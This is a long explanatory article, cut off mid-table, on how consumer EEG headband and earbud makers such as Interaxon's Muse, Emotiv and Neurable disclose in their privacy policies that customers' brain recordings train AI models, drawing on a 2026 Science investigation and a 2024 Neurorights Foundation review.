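# How consumer EEG companies disclose AI training on brain data in their privacy policies

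## What EEG headsets record and why companies train AI on it

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp or in the ear. Hospitals use it to detect seizures and study sleep. For more than a decade, companies have also sold EEG devices to the public, mainly headbands marketed for better sleep, calmer meditation or sharper focus. The Toronto company Interaxon launched its Muse headband in 2014 and a sleep version in 2019, according to Muse's *Our story* timeline. In February 2026, NextSense launched Smartbuds, earbuds that play sounds intended to guide the wearer into deeper sleep. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an overview by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as the first wireless earbuds with embedded EEG sensors.

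Companies that make consumer EEG devices can keep the recordings, and some train AI models on them. Customers would expect to learn this from the privacy policy, a company's public statement of what data it collects, why, and who it shares the data with. In November 2026, Science magazine and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network published a year-long investigation of 57 companies that collect brain data. The term covers both EEG recordings and what a company computes from them, such as sleep stages or attention scores. All figures cited here from the investigation come from other outlets' coverage, not from the Science article.

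### What the sensors pick up

When many nerve cells are active in step, their currents add up to a tiny voltage at the skin. The tissue and bone in between blur it. Each electrode therefore picks up a mixture of many sources, and its neighbours pick up much the same mixture, as Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou explain in *BrainCodes* (2026). EEG tracks changes within fractions of a second but gives only a rough idea of where they occur. Much of the signal is rhythmic. Delta waves, at roughly 1 to 4 cycles a second, mark deep sleep, while alpha waves, at around 8 to 13, strengthen when a relaxed person closes their eyes.

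A clinical recording typically uses about 20 electrodes across the head, and research caps often carry 64 or 128. The Muse S has two on the forehead and two behind the ears, plus a reference electrode against which it measures the others. It has none over the top or back of the head. It takes 256 readings a second, according to *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates*, a pilot study that used the headband. In a migraine study, *ERP evidence of heightened attentional response to visual stimuli*, experimenters used a Muse headband without gel, but they dampened the skin under the sensors. They also asked participants to keep still because movement disturbs the signal, an instruction that people sleeping at home don't get.

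Tests of the hardware have had mixed results. Ratti, Waninger and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Medical and Consumer Wireless EEG Systems*, recorded five healthy people on two visits with two medical and two consumer devices. Muse's readings changed most between visits, though the sample was small and the Muse was an early model. A later study with the Muse S, *How is a psychotherapeutic process like a psychedelic drug?*, cites good agreement with two medical-grade devices, but more variation from head movement and blinks. For earbuds, the review *In-ear EEG wearables for brain activity assessment and cognitive rehabilitation* reports strong agreement between ear and scalp recordings.

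Even a few sensors record a good deal of information. Avramidis and colleagues ran AI models on recordings from Muse headbands and in-ear sensors. Their own model sorted the in-ear recordings into six sleep categories with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) of 53%, compared with 17% for guessing. On Muse recordings of people imagining movements, it reached 59% across three categories, compared with 33% for guessing. When the team simulated reducing fuller sets of electrodes to four, the model kept 91% of its performance on average.

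A four-sensor headband is far from able to transcribe inner speech. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 15 people silently imagined saying one of five phrases, such as "help me" or "thank you". The best model identified the phrase 56% of the time, using 64 electrodes and after training on other attempts by the same people. Some personal traits may be easier to extract than words. The same model separated recordings of people with major depression from those of healthy controls with 96% balanced accuracy, although the final test involved only ten people. Avramidis and colleagues caution that an EEG recording may reveal attributes beyond the one a task targets.

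### One night, from sensor to sleep report

Muse instructs new owners of its headband to start by downloading the company's app and creating an account. During the night, the headband's sensors pick up voltages, and the headband converts them into numbers and sends them wirelessly to the phone. This stream of numbers, called the raw signal, contains 256 readings a second from each of four sensors, or nearly 28 million numbers over seven and a half hours of sleep.

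Software then condenses the signal. A common first step is to calculate how strong each rhythm is. In *Hyperscanning EEG Paradigm Applied to Remote vs. Face-To-Face Learning in Managerial Contexts*, a study with Muse headbands, a phone app did this with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and produced separate values for delta, theta, alpha and beta waves. Sleep recordings are usually divided into 30-second stretches, and sleep laboratories assign each one to one of five stages: awake, two lighter stages, deep sleep, and REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Muse's sample report for customers has four stages (awake, REM, light and deep), along with the time asleep and an overall score. Another Muse page adds a measure of slow-wave intensity and the share of the night spent on the right side.

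Some companies' privacy policies distinguish the raw signal from the scores computed from it. Neurosity's *Privacy Policy* uses "Sensor Data" for brainwave patterns and "Processed Data" for results the company generates from them, such as calm. The distinction matters for AI training because nobody can reconstruct a night's brainwaves from a sleep score of 76, but a company that keeps the raw signal can analyze it years later in ways no one had thought of when it was recorded.

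Where the data are stored depends on the product. Healium's *Privacy Policy Notice* describes cloud storage from which users retrieve their earlier sessions. BrainBit states that its app keeps certain processed brain data only on the phone, does not send them to its servers, and deletes them after at most two days. Interaxon clearly receives recordings on a large scale, since Muse reported over a billion minutes of brain activity from more than 16 million sessions in a June 2025 press release.

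### How a brain foundation model learns

Developers used to build a separate model for each task in interpreting EEG. Each model learned to connect patterns in recordings with labels that experts had assigned segment by segment, such as "seizure" or "non-seizure". *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neurologist may spend days on recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and that good practice often calls for several experts to agree on each label. By contrast, developers of a brain foundation model first train it on many people's unlabelled recordings, then adapt it to particular tasks.

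To build their model REVE, for example, El Ouahidi and colleagues gathered 61,415 hours of EEG from 24,274 people, using 92 datasets that are public or available on request. They converted all the recordings to 200 readings a second and cut the signal from each electrode into one-second patches that overlap by a tenth of a second. The model represents each patch as a list of numbers, to which it adds the electrode's position on the head and the patch's place in time. Because the model takes electrode positions as coordinates, it can handle both a cap with 128 electrodes and a device with four.

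The training program then hides 55% of the patches. It removes them in blocks that extend 3 centimetres across the scalp and 3 seconds in time, because the model could fill scattered gaps by copying the nearly identical signal next to them. One part of the model, the encoder, processes the visible patches, and a smaller part, the decoder, uses the result to reconstruct the hidden signal. The program measures the error as the absolute difference between the reconstruction and the true signal, averaged over the hidden patches, and adjusts the model to reduce it. This training uses no labels saying what the recordings mean. To reconstruct the hidden signal well, the model must learn regularities, such as how a rhythm continues or how activity at one electrode relates to activity at another.

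After this first phase, called pretraining, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. To build a sleep stager, they attach a small classifier and train it on nights of sleep that experts have scored, first with the encoder frozen and then updating both parts. REVE reached 78% balanced accuracy across five sleep stages on a public collection of recordings from 100 people, with 80 people used for training and 10 for the final test. With seizure labels instead of sleep stages, developers could turn the same encoder into a seizure detector.

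In a test with four kinds of imagined movement, REVE scored 65% when the team first pretrained it on unlabelled recordings and 54% when they used only the labelled examples.

### A seizure detector for intensive care

The potential benefit of training AI on EEG is easiest to see in a hospital. Patients in intensive care can have seizures without visible signs, and staff usually review the EEG only every one to two hours. A technologist may need up to two hours to review a full day's recording. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) describes a system, developed with the startup Piramidal, that reads 24 hours of EEG in seconds and is meant to alert a technologist to likely seizures as they happen.

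Piramidal's model was trained on publicly available EEG, and the partners then fine-tuned it on recordings from the clinic. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians annotated thousands of hours of EEG for the project. In a pilot study, the system detected about nine of ten seizures. The clinic also reports a specificity of about 90%, which it explains as nine of ten flagged events being real seizures. But specificity is a different measure, the share of seizure-free stretches that the software correctly leaves unflagged. On a ward where seizures are rare, most alarms could be false even at 90% specificity, so the nine-in-ten figure for alarms is more reassuring.

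The pilot used past recordings rather than live monitoring of patients, and the clinic was still validating the system on patterns other than seizures. In April 2026, the clinic expected approval from the US Food and Drug Administration within months. The clinic gives no total for the training data. The often-repeated figure of more than 4 million hours appears in press coverage, such as *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the *Science* investigation.

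Cleveland Clinic does not list consumer headbands among the sources of training data. The detector is good evidence that pretraining on large EEG collections can help patients, but weaker evidence that companies need their customers' overnight recordings to do this.

### Why companies want consumer recordings

Companies still have a commercial reason to want headband recordings. *Pretraining on Sleep Data Improves non-Sleep Biosignal Tasks* (2026) names "chronic label scarcity" as one of the problems that EEG foundation models are supposed to solve. Most headband recordings also lack expert labels, which once limited their use for AI. Developers can now pretrain a model on any reasonably clean recordings, labeled or not, and need experts only for the much smaller set used to adapt it.

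Consumer companies have far more EEG recordings than any hospital archive. Science found that the companies had accumulated tens of millions of hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. Muse reports a billion minutes, or about 17 million hours, some 270 times the amount used to train REVE. Headbands also record people at home, often the same person over many nights, whereas more than four fifths of REVE's hours came from clinical datasets. Interaxon and its competitor Emotiv have both trained models on users' recordings, and Muse advertises in its press release that its model can support new applications "without costly new datasets".

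Academic researchers saw the appeal of this data earlier. A team at McMaster University in Canada studied how brain activity differs with age and between women and men, using data from 6,000 people that Muse users had the option of sharing for research. One of the researchers told ScienceBlog in *Mind reader* that a laboratory could run one session with perhaps three people on a good day.

The evidence that more hours of EEG make a better model is weaker than the companies' enthusiasm suggests. Avramidis and colleagues pretrained BrainCodes on only about 820 hours, from 1,131 children and adolescents. Across seven standard tests it did slightly better than REVE, covering 61% of the distance between guessing and perfect scores, against REVE's 58%. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a comparison on 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of EEG, found that EEG foundation models did not consistently beat general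 time-series models pretrained without EEG. Design clearly matters as well as volume. But BrainCodes and REVE both learned from research and clinical data, so their results don't show what 17 million hours recorded in people's bedrooms would add. A company that already holds such an archive has enough reason to keep it because it can find out at little extra cost.

### The documents a buyer meets

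What a company may do with the archive depends partly on what it has told its customers and what they have accepted. Customers find this information in three places. The privacy policy describes how the company handles data. The terms of use, which some companies call an end user licence agreement, are the contract a person accepts to use the product. The consent screen is the step in an app or on a website where the user ticks a box or presses a button to accept these documents as a whole or to permit something specific, such as sharing recordings for research.

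Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* describes itself as an explanation of how the company collects, stores and uses data and what choices users have. It describes the terms of use as a legal agreement, and the company asks for and records users' consent to them at sign-up. Those terms include a statement that the user has read and agreed to the privacy policy, so a person can accept both documents at once without opening either.

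## What the Science investigation counted

The Science reporters, with support from the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, reviewed whatever privacy policies the 57 companies had published. *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*, the Center's web page for the project, describes brain data collection as part of a longer history of technology companies collecting people's location, browsing history and even DNA.

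Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) names only one of the 57 companies, Interaxon, which makes Muse. Other outlets also focus on Interaxon, and none prints the full list. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell how many of the companies sell headbands to the public and how many supply laboratories, employers or clinics. They also cannot look up the same policies and repeat the count.

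### Four counts, none of them about AI

Six of the 57 companies (about 11%) explicitly ruled out selling brain data, and more than two-thirds allowed the data to go to a buyer if the company was sold. Eleven (19%) had a privacy policy that covered only website visitors, and four (7%) had no privacy policy. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, and Tech Times UK both report these results.

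A website policy usually covers things like cookies, IP addresses and payment details, so someone who buys a headband from one of those 11 companies can't learn from it what happens to their brain recordings. Including the four companies with no policy, 15 of 57 (about 26%) had no privacy policy covering the recordings their products make.

The other 42 companies had a policy that covered more than the website. The result on new owners applies to "more than two-thirds" of the 57 companies, which means at least 39. If the reporters counted only companies whose product policies permit a transfer to a new owner, at least 39 of those 42 companies (93%) permit it. But the reporters may also have counted companies with a general transfer clause in a website policy, or companies that don't address the question. The coverage doesn't include their counting rule.

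Fifty-one companies made no explicit promise about selling brain data, but that doesn't mean they sell it. Some may have promised not to sell personal information in general, without mentioning brain data, and others may never have considered the matter. Even a firm promise not to sell brain data wouldn't stop a company from training its own AI model on it.

None of the four counts measures how many companies train AI on users' recordings, or how many of those disclose it. Tom's Hardware reports that "several" companies are using recordings to develop brain foundation models and initially failed to spell this out in their privacy policies. 許 writes that most companies failed to do so. Neither gives a number. "Several" is the safer reading because the coverage doesn't give the total number of companies that train AI, which is needed to support a claim about most of them.

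### An earlier review of 30 companies

The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for human rights law to protect brain activity, published a review of 30 companies' policies in April 2024, before the Science investigation. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) explains the method in enough detail for readers to see how the team arrived at most of its figures. The authors are not neutral, since Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist, chairs the foundation and Jared Genser is its outside general counsel.

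The team searched the internet for products that record neural activity and that the public could buy or pre-order. It left out medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. The final 30 companies included Muse, Emotiv, BrainBit, Neurosity and Healium. According to the team's product tables, 27 companies used EEG, and two used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. The tables list only electrical stimulation for the remaining company, Flow Neuroscience, which seems to conflict with the exclusion of stimulation-only devices.

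The researchers collected each company's privacy policy, terms of use and similar agreements. From August 2023, they wrote to every company asking for any other document that customers had to accept, and sent two reminders to those that didn't answer. Eleven companies replied, and none supplied another policy. Two researchers then read each document separately and answered a fixed set of questions, such as whether customers can delete their data. They recorded "yes", "no" or "unclear" and copied the wording that supported the answer. When they disagreed, they consulted a third researcher.

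Eight of the 30 companies (27%) had a policy that covered only website visitors. Another nine had documents that covered the product but never mentioned neural data. The remaining 13 mentioned it, under names such as "sensor data" or "EEG data". In total, 17 of the 30 companies (57%) did not mention neural data, a share that the investigation's summary rounds up to 60%.

The answers to six of the team's other questions show how much the documents left open:

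| Question about the 30 companies | Yes | No | Silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company share personal information with third parties? | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Does it sell data? | 2 (implied) | 4 | 24 |
| Can data pass to a new owner in a merger or sale? | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Can users withdraw consent? | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Can users delete their data? | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Does the company mention encryption? | 6 | – | 24 |

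Genser and colleagues often treated a company's silence as permission. They concluded that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties, although only 20 said so and the other nine were unclear. They also concluded that over 85% of companies could sell consumer data under certain circumstances, by combining two companies that implied they sell data with 24 that didn't mention the subject. Counting only the companies that implied sales would give two, or 7%. The broader count is defensible because customers of the other 24 have no promise that their data won't be sold, but it isn't a count of companies that sell data.

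Tech Times UK repeats, alongside the Science results, the finding that 29 of 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits on that access. This finding rests on the same presumption. Genser and colleagues explain in a footnote that they found a presumption of access in every company's documents, "either by explanation or by omission". The one company that did not appear to have access was g.tec medical engineering, whose Unicorn headset sends recordings straight to the customer's own computer. The researchers learned this from emails with the company, and would presumably have counted all 30 companies if they had relied on policies alone.

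The inclusion of some of the 29 companies that appear to have access to users' EEG data is debatable. Emotiv stated that only the user and a limited number of its staff should have access to EEG data, and Mendi stated that its team sees personal data only on a strict need-to-know basis. The investigation gave these limits little weight because the companies set the terms themselves. FocusCalm's inclusion is harder to explain. Its policy, which the investigation quotes, states that all EEG data remain in the app on the user's device and that the app purges them after each use. The investigation also notes that these data do not go to the cloud. The finding is a reasonable warning about how few companies put real limits in writing, but 29 is probably too high a count of the companies that hold their customers' recordings.

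### Why the two reviews do not show a trend

Both reviews looked at whether a policy covered the product, whether the company ruled out selling data, and whether data could pass to a new owner.

| | Genser and colleagues, 2024 | Science, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reviewed | 30 | 57 |
| Policy for website visitors only | 8 (27%) | 11 (19%) |
| No privacy policy at all | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| States that it does not sell | 4 (13%), data in general | 6 (11%), brain data |
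| Allows transfer to a new owner | 12 (40%) | more than two-thirds |

The table's two columns describe different groups of companies, and the reviewers may not have asked the same questions. The columns are therefore weak evidence of change over time, both for transfer clauses, which were much more common in the later group, and for the share of companies without a product policy, which was 27% in the earlier group and 26% in the later one.

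The 2024 review included only consumer products. Coverage of the later review describes its 57 companies only as companies that collect brain data. The market has also grown, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *neurotech market atlas*, from a small number of research-focused companies when it began in the 2010s to a diverse range of wearables and software. Newer companies may write longer policies or copy a standard template that includes a transfer clause, which can change the average even if established companies keep their policies the same.

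New companies alone could explain the rise in transfer clauses, but this is very unlikely. Suppose the 57 companies include all 30 from 2024, and none of the 30 has changed its policy. Twelve of them would have a transfer clause, so all 27 new companies would need one to reach 39, the lowest number above two-thirds. It's more likely that some older companies added clauses or dropped out of the sample, or that the Science reporters counted more generously. The published figures aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

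The wording of the questions matters too. A company that promises never to sell "your data" could count as a clear refusal in the 2024 review but fail a test that requires an explicit promise about brain data. In any case, the gap between 13% and 11% is less than one company in a group of 30.

To measure change, a researcher would have to apply the 2024 questions to the current policies of the same 30 companies, handle unanswered questions as the 2024 study did, and report new companies separately. Even that would not show a trend in disclosures about AI training, because Genser and colleagues did not count them.

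### What a privacy policy can prove

A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company has told its customers, so it is the right place to start when studying disclosure. If the policy, terms of use and consent screen never mention AI training, customers had no fair chance of learning about it from them. Policies are much weaker evidence of what a company does with the recordings.

A company may train AI on brain data even if its privacy policy doesn't mention it. Interaxon trained a model on customers' recordings while its policy did not mention AI training, so customers of other companies can't take silence as reassurance, and counting every company with a silent policy as one that doesn't train AI would miss such cases. But many of these companies may have neither the data nor the staff to build a brain foundation model, so counting them all as companies that train AI would exaggerate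 the practice. Neuphony, one of the companies in the 2024 review, reported just over 200 individual users at the time, besides sessions at its "Brain Gyms".

Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps a promise not to sell data, because they can't see its contracts and server records. The company also might not count it as a sale if it gives recordings to a research partner or exchanges them for help developing a product. Of the 30 companies in the 2024 review, 20 reserved the right to share personal information, though only two implied that they sold data. Someone worried about where their recordings end up would need to read the passages on sharing as closely as any promise about sales.

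A review can also miss statements that a company makes outside its privacy policy. Genser and colleagues note that Neurable's privacy policy did not mention encryption, but its website advertised encrypted storage and promised never to sell users' data. They also counted only documents that a shopper could find on the website before buying, and some companies may show customers a further privacy agreement during app setup. If the Science reporters worked the same way, some of the 15 companies without a product policy may have one that appears only after purchase, too late to help someone decide whether to buy the device.

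Genser and colleagues included NeuroSky among the 22 companies with a relevant policy, although that policy applied to only one app for its headset. Customers could find nothing about data practices for its other products. A yes-or-no count doesn't show whether a policy covers all of a company's products.

Counts of companies also give little idea of how many people are affected, because every company counts equally. In 2024 Muse reported over 200,000 users, about a thousand times Neuphony's number of individual users. Without the list of companies and their user numbers, nobody can tell whether the 26% of companies without a product policy serve a large share of headset owners or hardly any. For AI training, the size of a company's archive matters even more, since one large company can hold more hours of recordings than dozens of small ones.

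The Open Knowledge Foundation's *the neurotech booth at rightscon that never happened* (2026) describes a project to catalogue devices that people can buy without a prescription. The team set out to study what the devices are like to use and how data flows, as well as the terms and regulations that apply. It found ambiguous privacy policies and companies that reserve the right to secondary use, meaning use of data for purposes other than the service the customer supplied it for.

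By monitoring the traffic between an app and a company's servers, a researcher may be able to establish whether recordings leave the phone and where they go, which a policy review can't show. That would have helped with FocusCalm, where the written policy and the investigation's count suggest different conclusions. But AI training usually takes place later, on computers that outsiders can't observe. To learn whether a company has trained AI on its stored recordings, researchers need an inspection of its systems, a published description of the model, or a direct answer from the company. Interaxon acknowledged the training, as 許 reports.

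## Whether a policy tells users about AI training

Few customers will question an EEG company directly, as the Science reporters did with Interaxon, so customers depend on the privacy policy. The test of disclosure is therefore what a careful reader could learn from it. Full disclosure would state that the company trains AI models on brain data, which data it uses, what the models are for, who trains them, and what choice the customer has.

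Each of these points could change a customer's decision. Someone may accept training on sleep scores but not on the raw signal, or on future recordings but not on those of the past five years. They may also care whether the model improves their own sleep report or is licensed to a drug maker. The company that trains the model may not be the one that sold the device. Neurable, which develops brain-sensing headphones, reserves the right in its policy of August 30, 2024 to share de-identified data with third parties for its "lawful business purposes". A customer who learns about the training but finds no way to refuse it can only stop using the product.

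Training a model on a recording changes the model, which the company can then use on other people. Running a model on a recording, for example to work out last night's sleep stages, leaves the model the same. In its privacy policy of September 10, 2019, Neurosity mentions machine learning only in the definition of "Processed Data", the scores it computes. It uses the word "training" for an exercise in which the user imagines movements and in a passage about customer service calls, but not for training AI.

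A policy can leave out all five points and still be lawful. Whether the omission deceives customers is a separate question under consumer protection law.

### Interaxon's brain model

Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of Muse recordings to train a brain foundation model, according to Bradbury's account of the Science investigation. The company first removed names and email addresses, although this may not be enough to make the recordings anonymous. Interaxon's privacy policy did not mention that users' recordings could train AI. When Science asked about this, chief marketing officer Nadia Kumentas agreed that "users should be explicitly informed", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Interaxon then changed the policy.

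Muse publicized the model in 2025. On March 18, it announced a new headband, the Muse S Athena, and stated that its "Foundational Brain Model" had been trained on over 80,000 sessions in the company's EEG database. In June, it issued a second press release, largely about the model, in which Kumentas described brain activity as a language that foundation models can learn and interpret. Muse also told shoppers on its website that its billion minutes of data "fuels Athena's AI-powered neurofeedback". However, its privacy policy still didn't mention AI training when Science questioned the company.

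These announcements left it unclear which recordings Interaxon had used. A 2025 IEEE Spectrum article reported that the model was trained on over a billion minutes of brain data, collected from Muse users over the previous decade. But 50,000 hours is only 3 million minutes, or 0.3% of a billion. The figure of 80,000 sessions fits the smaller amount much better, because sessions in the archive average about an hour, for a total of roughly 80,000 hours. Most likely, the whole archive holds over a billion minutes and the model was trained on a small part of it.

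The 80,000 sessions are only one in 200 of the 16 million that Muse reported, but they could include recordings from many people. If Interaxon had picked them at random, someone with 100 sessions would have had about a 40% chance of contributing at least one. Neither the announcements nor the coverage of the investigation explains how the company chose the recordings, so Muse owners can't tell whether theirs were included.

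The June press release gives the most detail about the model's purpose. Some uses, such as more accurate sleep staging, directly serve the person wearing the headband, but others go well beyond a sleep report. Muse wrote that the model could group people by neural patterns that may reflect early cognitive decline, and that accurate sleep scoring at home would make clinical trials cheaper. It also advertised its technology's "plug-in potential for pharma, research, and health tech". A customer who bought a headband to sleep better might be glad to support these uses, but would be unlikely to guess them from the nightly report.

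None of the outlets quotes the old policy or the new one, and their summaries of the new wording differ slightly. Bradbury writes that the policy now says the company uses de-identified data to train machine learning models. According to Tech Times UK, it says that the company *could* do so, which only reserves the right. Either wording would be a clear improvement, because readers can now learn about the training and the de-identification. Neither summary mentions the model's purposes or a way to refuse, though the policy may cover both.

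The new wording also appeared after Interaxon had already used some people's recordings for training, so those people had no chance to consider the training beforehand. The wording can still inform their decisions about future recordings.

Muse users have had the option of sharing data for research, and IEEE Spectrum links the size of Interaxon's archive to a programme of this kind. The coverage doesn't say whether all 50,000 hours of recordings came from those volunteers. If they did, the omission would be less serious, because the volunteers had at least agreed to some use beyond their own reports. Even then, agreeing to a study of how brain activity changes with age is not the same as agreeing to help build a commercial AI model, and Kumentas did not claim that users already knew about it.

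### What Emotiv's policy says about recordings

Emotiv's case is similar, but its full policy is available. The company trained what it calls a "Large Brain Model" on recordings from users of its higher-end devices, as 許 reports, and has since promised to train only on data from users who opt in. Emotiv's policy of July 3, 2025 does not mention AI, machine learning or model training. 許 gives no date for the training, so an earlier version of the policy may have applied at the time.

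The section on how Emotiv uses personal information lists eight purposes, but these don't cover customers' recordings because Emotiv does not count EEG data as personal information. Customers could easily miss the clause that does cover them, which comes later under the heading "What steps do we take to protect your Personal Information?" Under that clause, users who accept the end user licence agreement also accept that their "non-identifiable EEG Data" will be available to Emotiv for providing the services, for "scientific and historical research purposes", and for improving the services.

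The clause covers more than brainwaves, because the policy defines EEG data to include results computed from the signals, such as performance metrics, mental commands and facial expressions. A reader who found both passages would learn that Emotiv can use a wide range of data for research and product improvement, but not that the company trains an AI model.

Emotiv discloses more outside its privacy policy. In a 2025 help page, *How is my data stored and used?*, it says that stored EEG data will "enhance our ability to develop new algorithms". The page also mentions "scientific and commercial research", while the policy mentions only scientific and historical research. In a product summary, Emotiv says it uses more than 100 million minutes of EEG to improve its algorithms and "AI insights". It calls this the world's largest EEG dataset, though Muse makes the same claim about a dataset ten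 times the size. On its "about" page, Emotiv describes brain data as the foundation for "cognitive AI infrastructure".

In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Emotiv's chief executive, Tan Le, compares EEG with the text used to train large language models and argues that more data makes both kinds of model more capable. Le also writes that Emotiv gave users the opportunity to share de-identified data for a global dataset that would benefit both researchers and users. This is a good argument for the company if those users understood what they were joining. But the 2025 policy makes data sharing part of accepting the licence agreement. Some apps let users opt out, but Emotiv then restricts the services it offers them. Users can also know that they are contributing to a dataset without realizing that the company will use it to train an AI model.

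Some of the people recorded may never have seen the policy. Laboratories and employers, as well as private customers, use Emotiv's products, and a researcher may record many volunteers through one account. Under the policy, account holders who provide information about someone else, such as a study participant, promise that they have that person's informed written consent. But a researcher can't properly explain AI training to volunteers if the policy doesn't mention it. The higher-end devices involved aren't specified, so it's unclear how many of the recordings came from people in this position.

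### From "improve the services" to "we train"

Companies vary in how explicitly they describe their use of brain data, and the wording can differ even within one company. Under its 2024 policy, Neurable may use personal information, including brainwave data, to improve its services and develop new ones. In a blog post, Neurable compares itself with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and explicitly says that it trains its models on "neurodata".

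The table lists the wording from least to most revealing. Interaxon is the only one of these companies that the coverage identifies as one of the 57 that Science reviewed.

| What a reader can learn | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The company improves its products | "product enhancement" | Neurosity, policy of September 10, 2019 |
| | "to improve the Services" | Emotiv, policy of July 3, 2025 |
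| It does research | "brain/body scientific research" | Neurosity, same policy |
| It creates new products | "develop new products and services" | Neurable, policy of August 30, 2024 |
| It develops algorithms with EEG data | "enhance our ability to develop new algorithms" | Emotiv, help page, 2025 |
| It trains AI models on brain data | "we train ours on ethically-sourced, consented, de-identified neurodata" | Neurable, undated blog post |
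| It trains AI models on its users' data | De-identified data train machine learning models (paraphrase) | Bradbury, on Muse's revised policy |

"Product enhancement" could mean anything from fixing a crash to building a foundation model. "Research" is narrower, but many readers will picture a university study with published results. Neurosity's policy describes two kinds of research. Users can choose whether to join research involving third parties and can withdraw later in the app's settings. But the policy lists the company's own "brain/body scientific research" alongside customer support and technical troubleshooting as a use of data from anyone who uses the app.

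"Algorithms" comes closer to describing AI training, but the word also covers fixed formulas that engineers can write without training anything, such as one that measures the strength of alpha waves. Readers who know the field will suspect that Emotiv's new algorithms include trained models, but other readers have little reason to think so.

Neurable says explicitly in a blog post that it trains AI on brain data, but it doesn't say whose. The data could come from customers, paid volunteers or both. The company does describe the data as "consented" and says it uses them only to make its product better for the user. None of this is in the 2024 privacy policy, where the example of improving services is Google Analytics, a tool that shows which features people use most. Neurable's *Terms of Service* also refer to a separate policy on consumer health data, so a careful customer has at least two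 policies to read.

The 2024 policy puts some limits on training. Neurable collects raw EEG only from users who opt in, and it promises to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose incompatible with the original one. These protections are stronger than anything in Emotiv's purposes clause. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether training an AI model is compatible with measuring someone's focus. If Neurable decides that it is, the promise doesn't require it to ask customers for consent again.

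A company can also limit AI training without mentioning it. *How we keep your data safe* (Shure, 2025) introduces the September 8, 2025 privacy policy of the earbud maker NextSense with a promise never to "sell, share, or use" customers' data without explicit consent. Read literally, this rules out training on the recordings of anyone who hasn't agreed to it. The wording of the company's request would determine how much customers knew when they agreed.

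A policy could cover all five points in two or three sentences. Interaxon, for example, could have written that it trains its own brain model on recordings from sleep and meditation sessions after removing names and email addresses, and that the model scores customers' sleep and may also support medical research and new products. It could also have said whether customers can refuse. Interaxon had already published much of this in its press releases.

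### Whether "improve the services" already covers training

A company could argue that a clause about improving its services already tells customers about AI training. Customers pay for results such as sleep stages, so the software that produces them is part of the service, and developers improve that software by training it on recordings. On this argument, a policy that lets the company use recordings to improve the service also allows training, and anyone who has read the policy has fair notice.

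The first part of the argument is sound. Hardly anyone buys a headband to look at raw voltages, and Muse credited the brain model with the headband's sleep staging in a June 2025 press release. For Athena owners, the model is clearly part of the product.

Training is also a normal way to improve this kind of software. A company that used recordings only to make its own app's sleep stager more accurate could reasonably claim that "improve the services" describes what it did. This would be true even if the added data did not help, because the clause covers failed attempts to improve a product.

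The clause fits less well when the model is also meant for other products. Muse promoted its model as a starting point for work on cognitive decline, mental health and digital therapeutics (software intended to treat illness). Emotiv's policy defines its services as those "we provide to you". If Emotiv used a headset owner's recordings to build a tool for a drug company, that would not obviously improve anything it provides to the owner. Neurable's policy lists improving its services and developing new ones as separate purposes, which suggests that improving services doesn't automatically include developing new ones.

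If a company trains a model to score customers' sleep and then adapts it for a clinical trial, the clause describes only the first use. Customers can't learn from it about the second, which may be the one they would object to. This is a problem even if, as the company might reply, adapting the model takes nothing further from them.

Even when the clause permits the training, customers may not know about it, because they can agree to "improvement" without realizing that it includes AI. Neurable's Google Analytics example would lead most readers to think of usage statistics. Asking headset owners what they think the phrase covers would be the best way to find out. Kumentas's statement is some evidence that the phrase isn't enough to inform them, since Interaxon had an interest in saying that its policy already covered the training. But agreeing with the reporters may also have been the easiest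 way to limit the damage.

Companies have a stronger defence than the wording of the clause, because a privacy policy normally describes what a company wants to achieve with data and would become unreadable if it listed every technique. Engineers used people's recordings to adjust sleep software long before foundation models existed, and few customers would have expected a notice about it. Training doesn't require an employee to look at any one person's recording, and every user may benefit from the result. Mentioning AI could also scare people away from something that does them no harm.

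This is a fair defence of small adjustments to existing software, but a foundation model differs in ways customers may care about. While a hand-tuned threshold has little use outside its product, a foundation model can become a valuable asset in its own right, which the company can adapt for new markets long after a customer has stopped wearing the headband.

Naming the training wouldn't make a policy unreadable, either. Emotiv's already runs to several thousand words, including a paragraph on social media features, so one sentence about AI would add little. If a company fears that disclosing the training would lead some customers to refuse, it knows that the information matters to their decision.

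## Whether a recording without a name is still personal

Muse reportedly trains AI on de-identified data, and Emotiv calls its users' EEG non-identifiable. These descriptions matter because many rights in privacy policies and laws apply only to personal information, meaning data that identify a person or that someone could link to one. A company that no longer counts a recording as personal information can keep it, share it and train AI on it with far fewer obligations. But a recording without a name may still be personal, depending on what else the company kept and what anyone could compare the recording with.

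### One record at four grades of identifiability

A hypothetical customer, Anna Berg, is 41 and left-handed and lives in Bergen. She wears a headband for one night, and the company stores the raw signal and a result computed from it, 48 minutes of deep sleep. The table shows her full record first, then the record at each grade.

| Grade | What the company stores | What could still lead to Anna |
|---|---|---|
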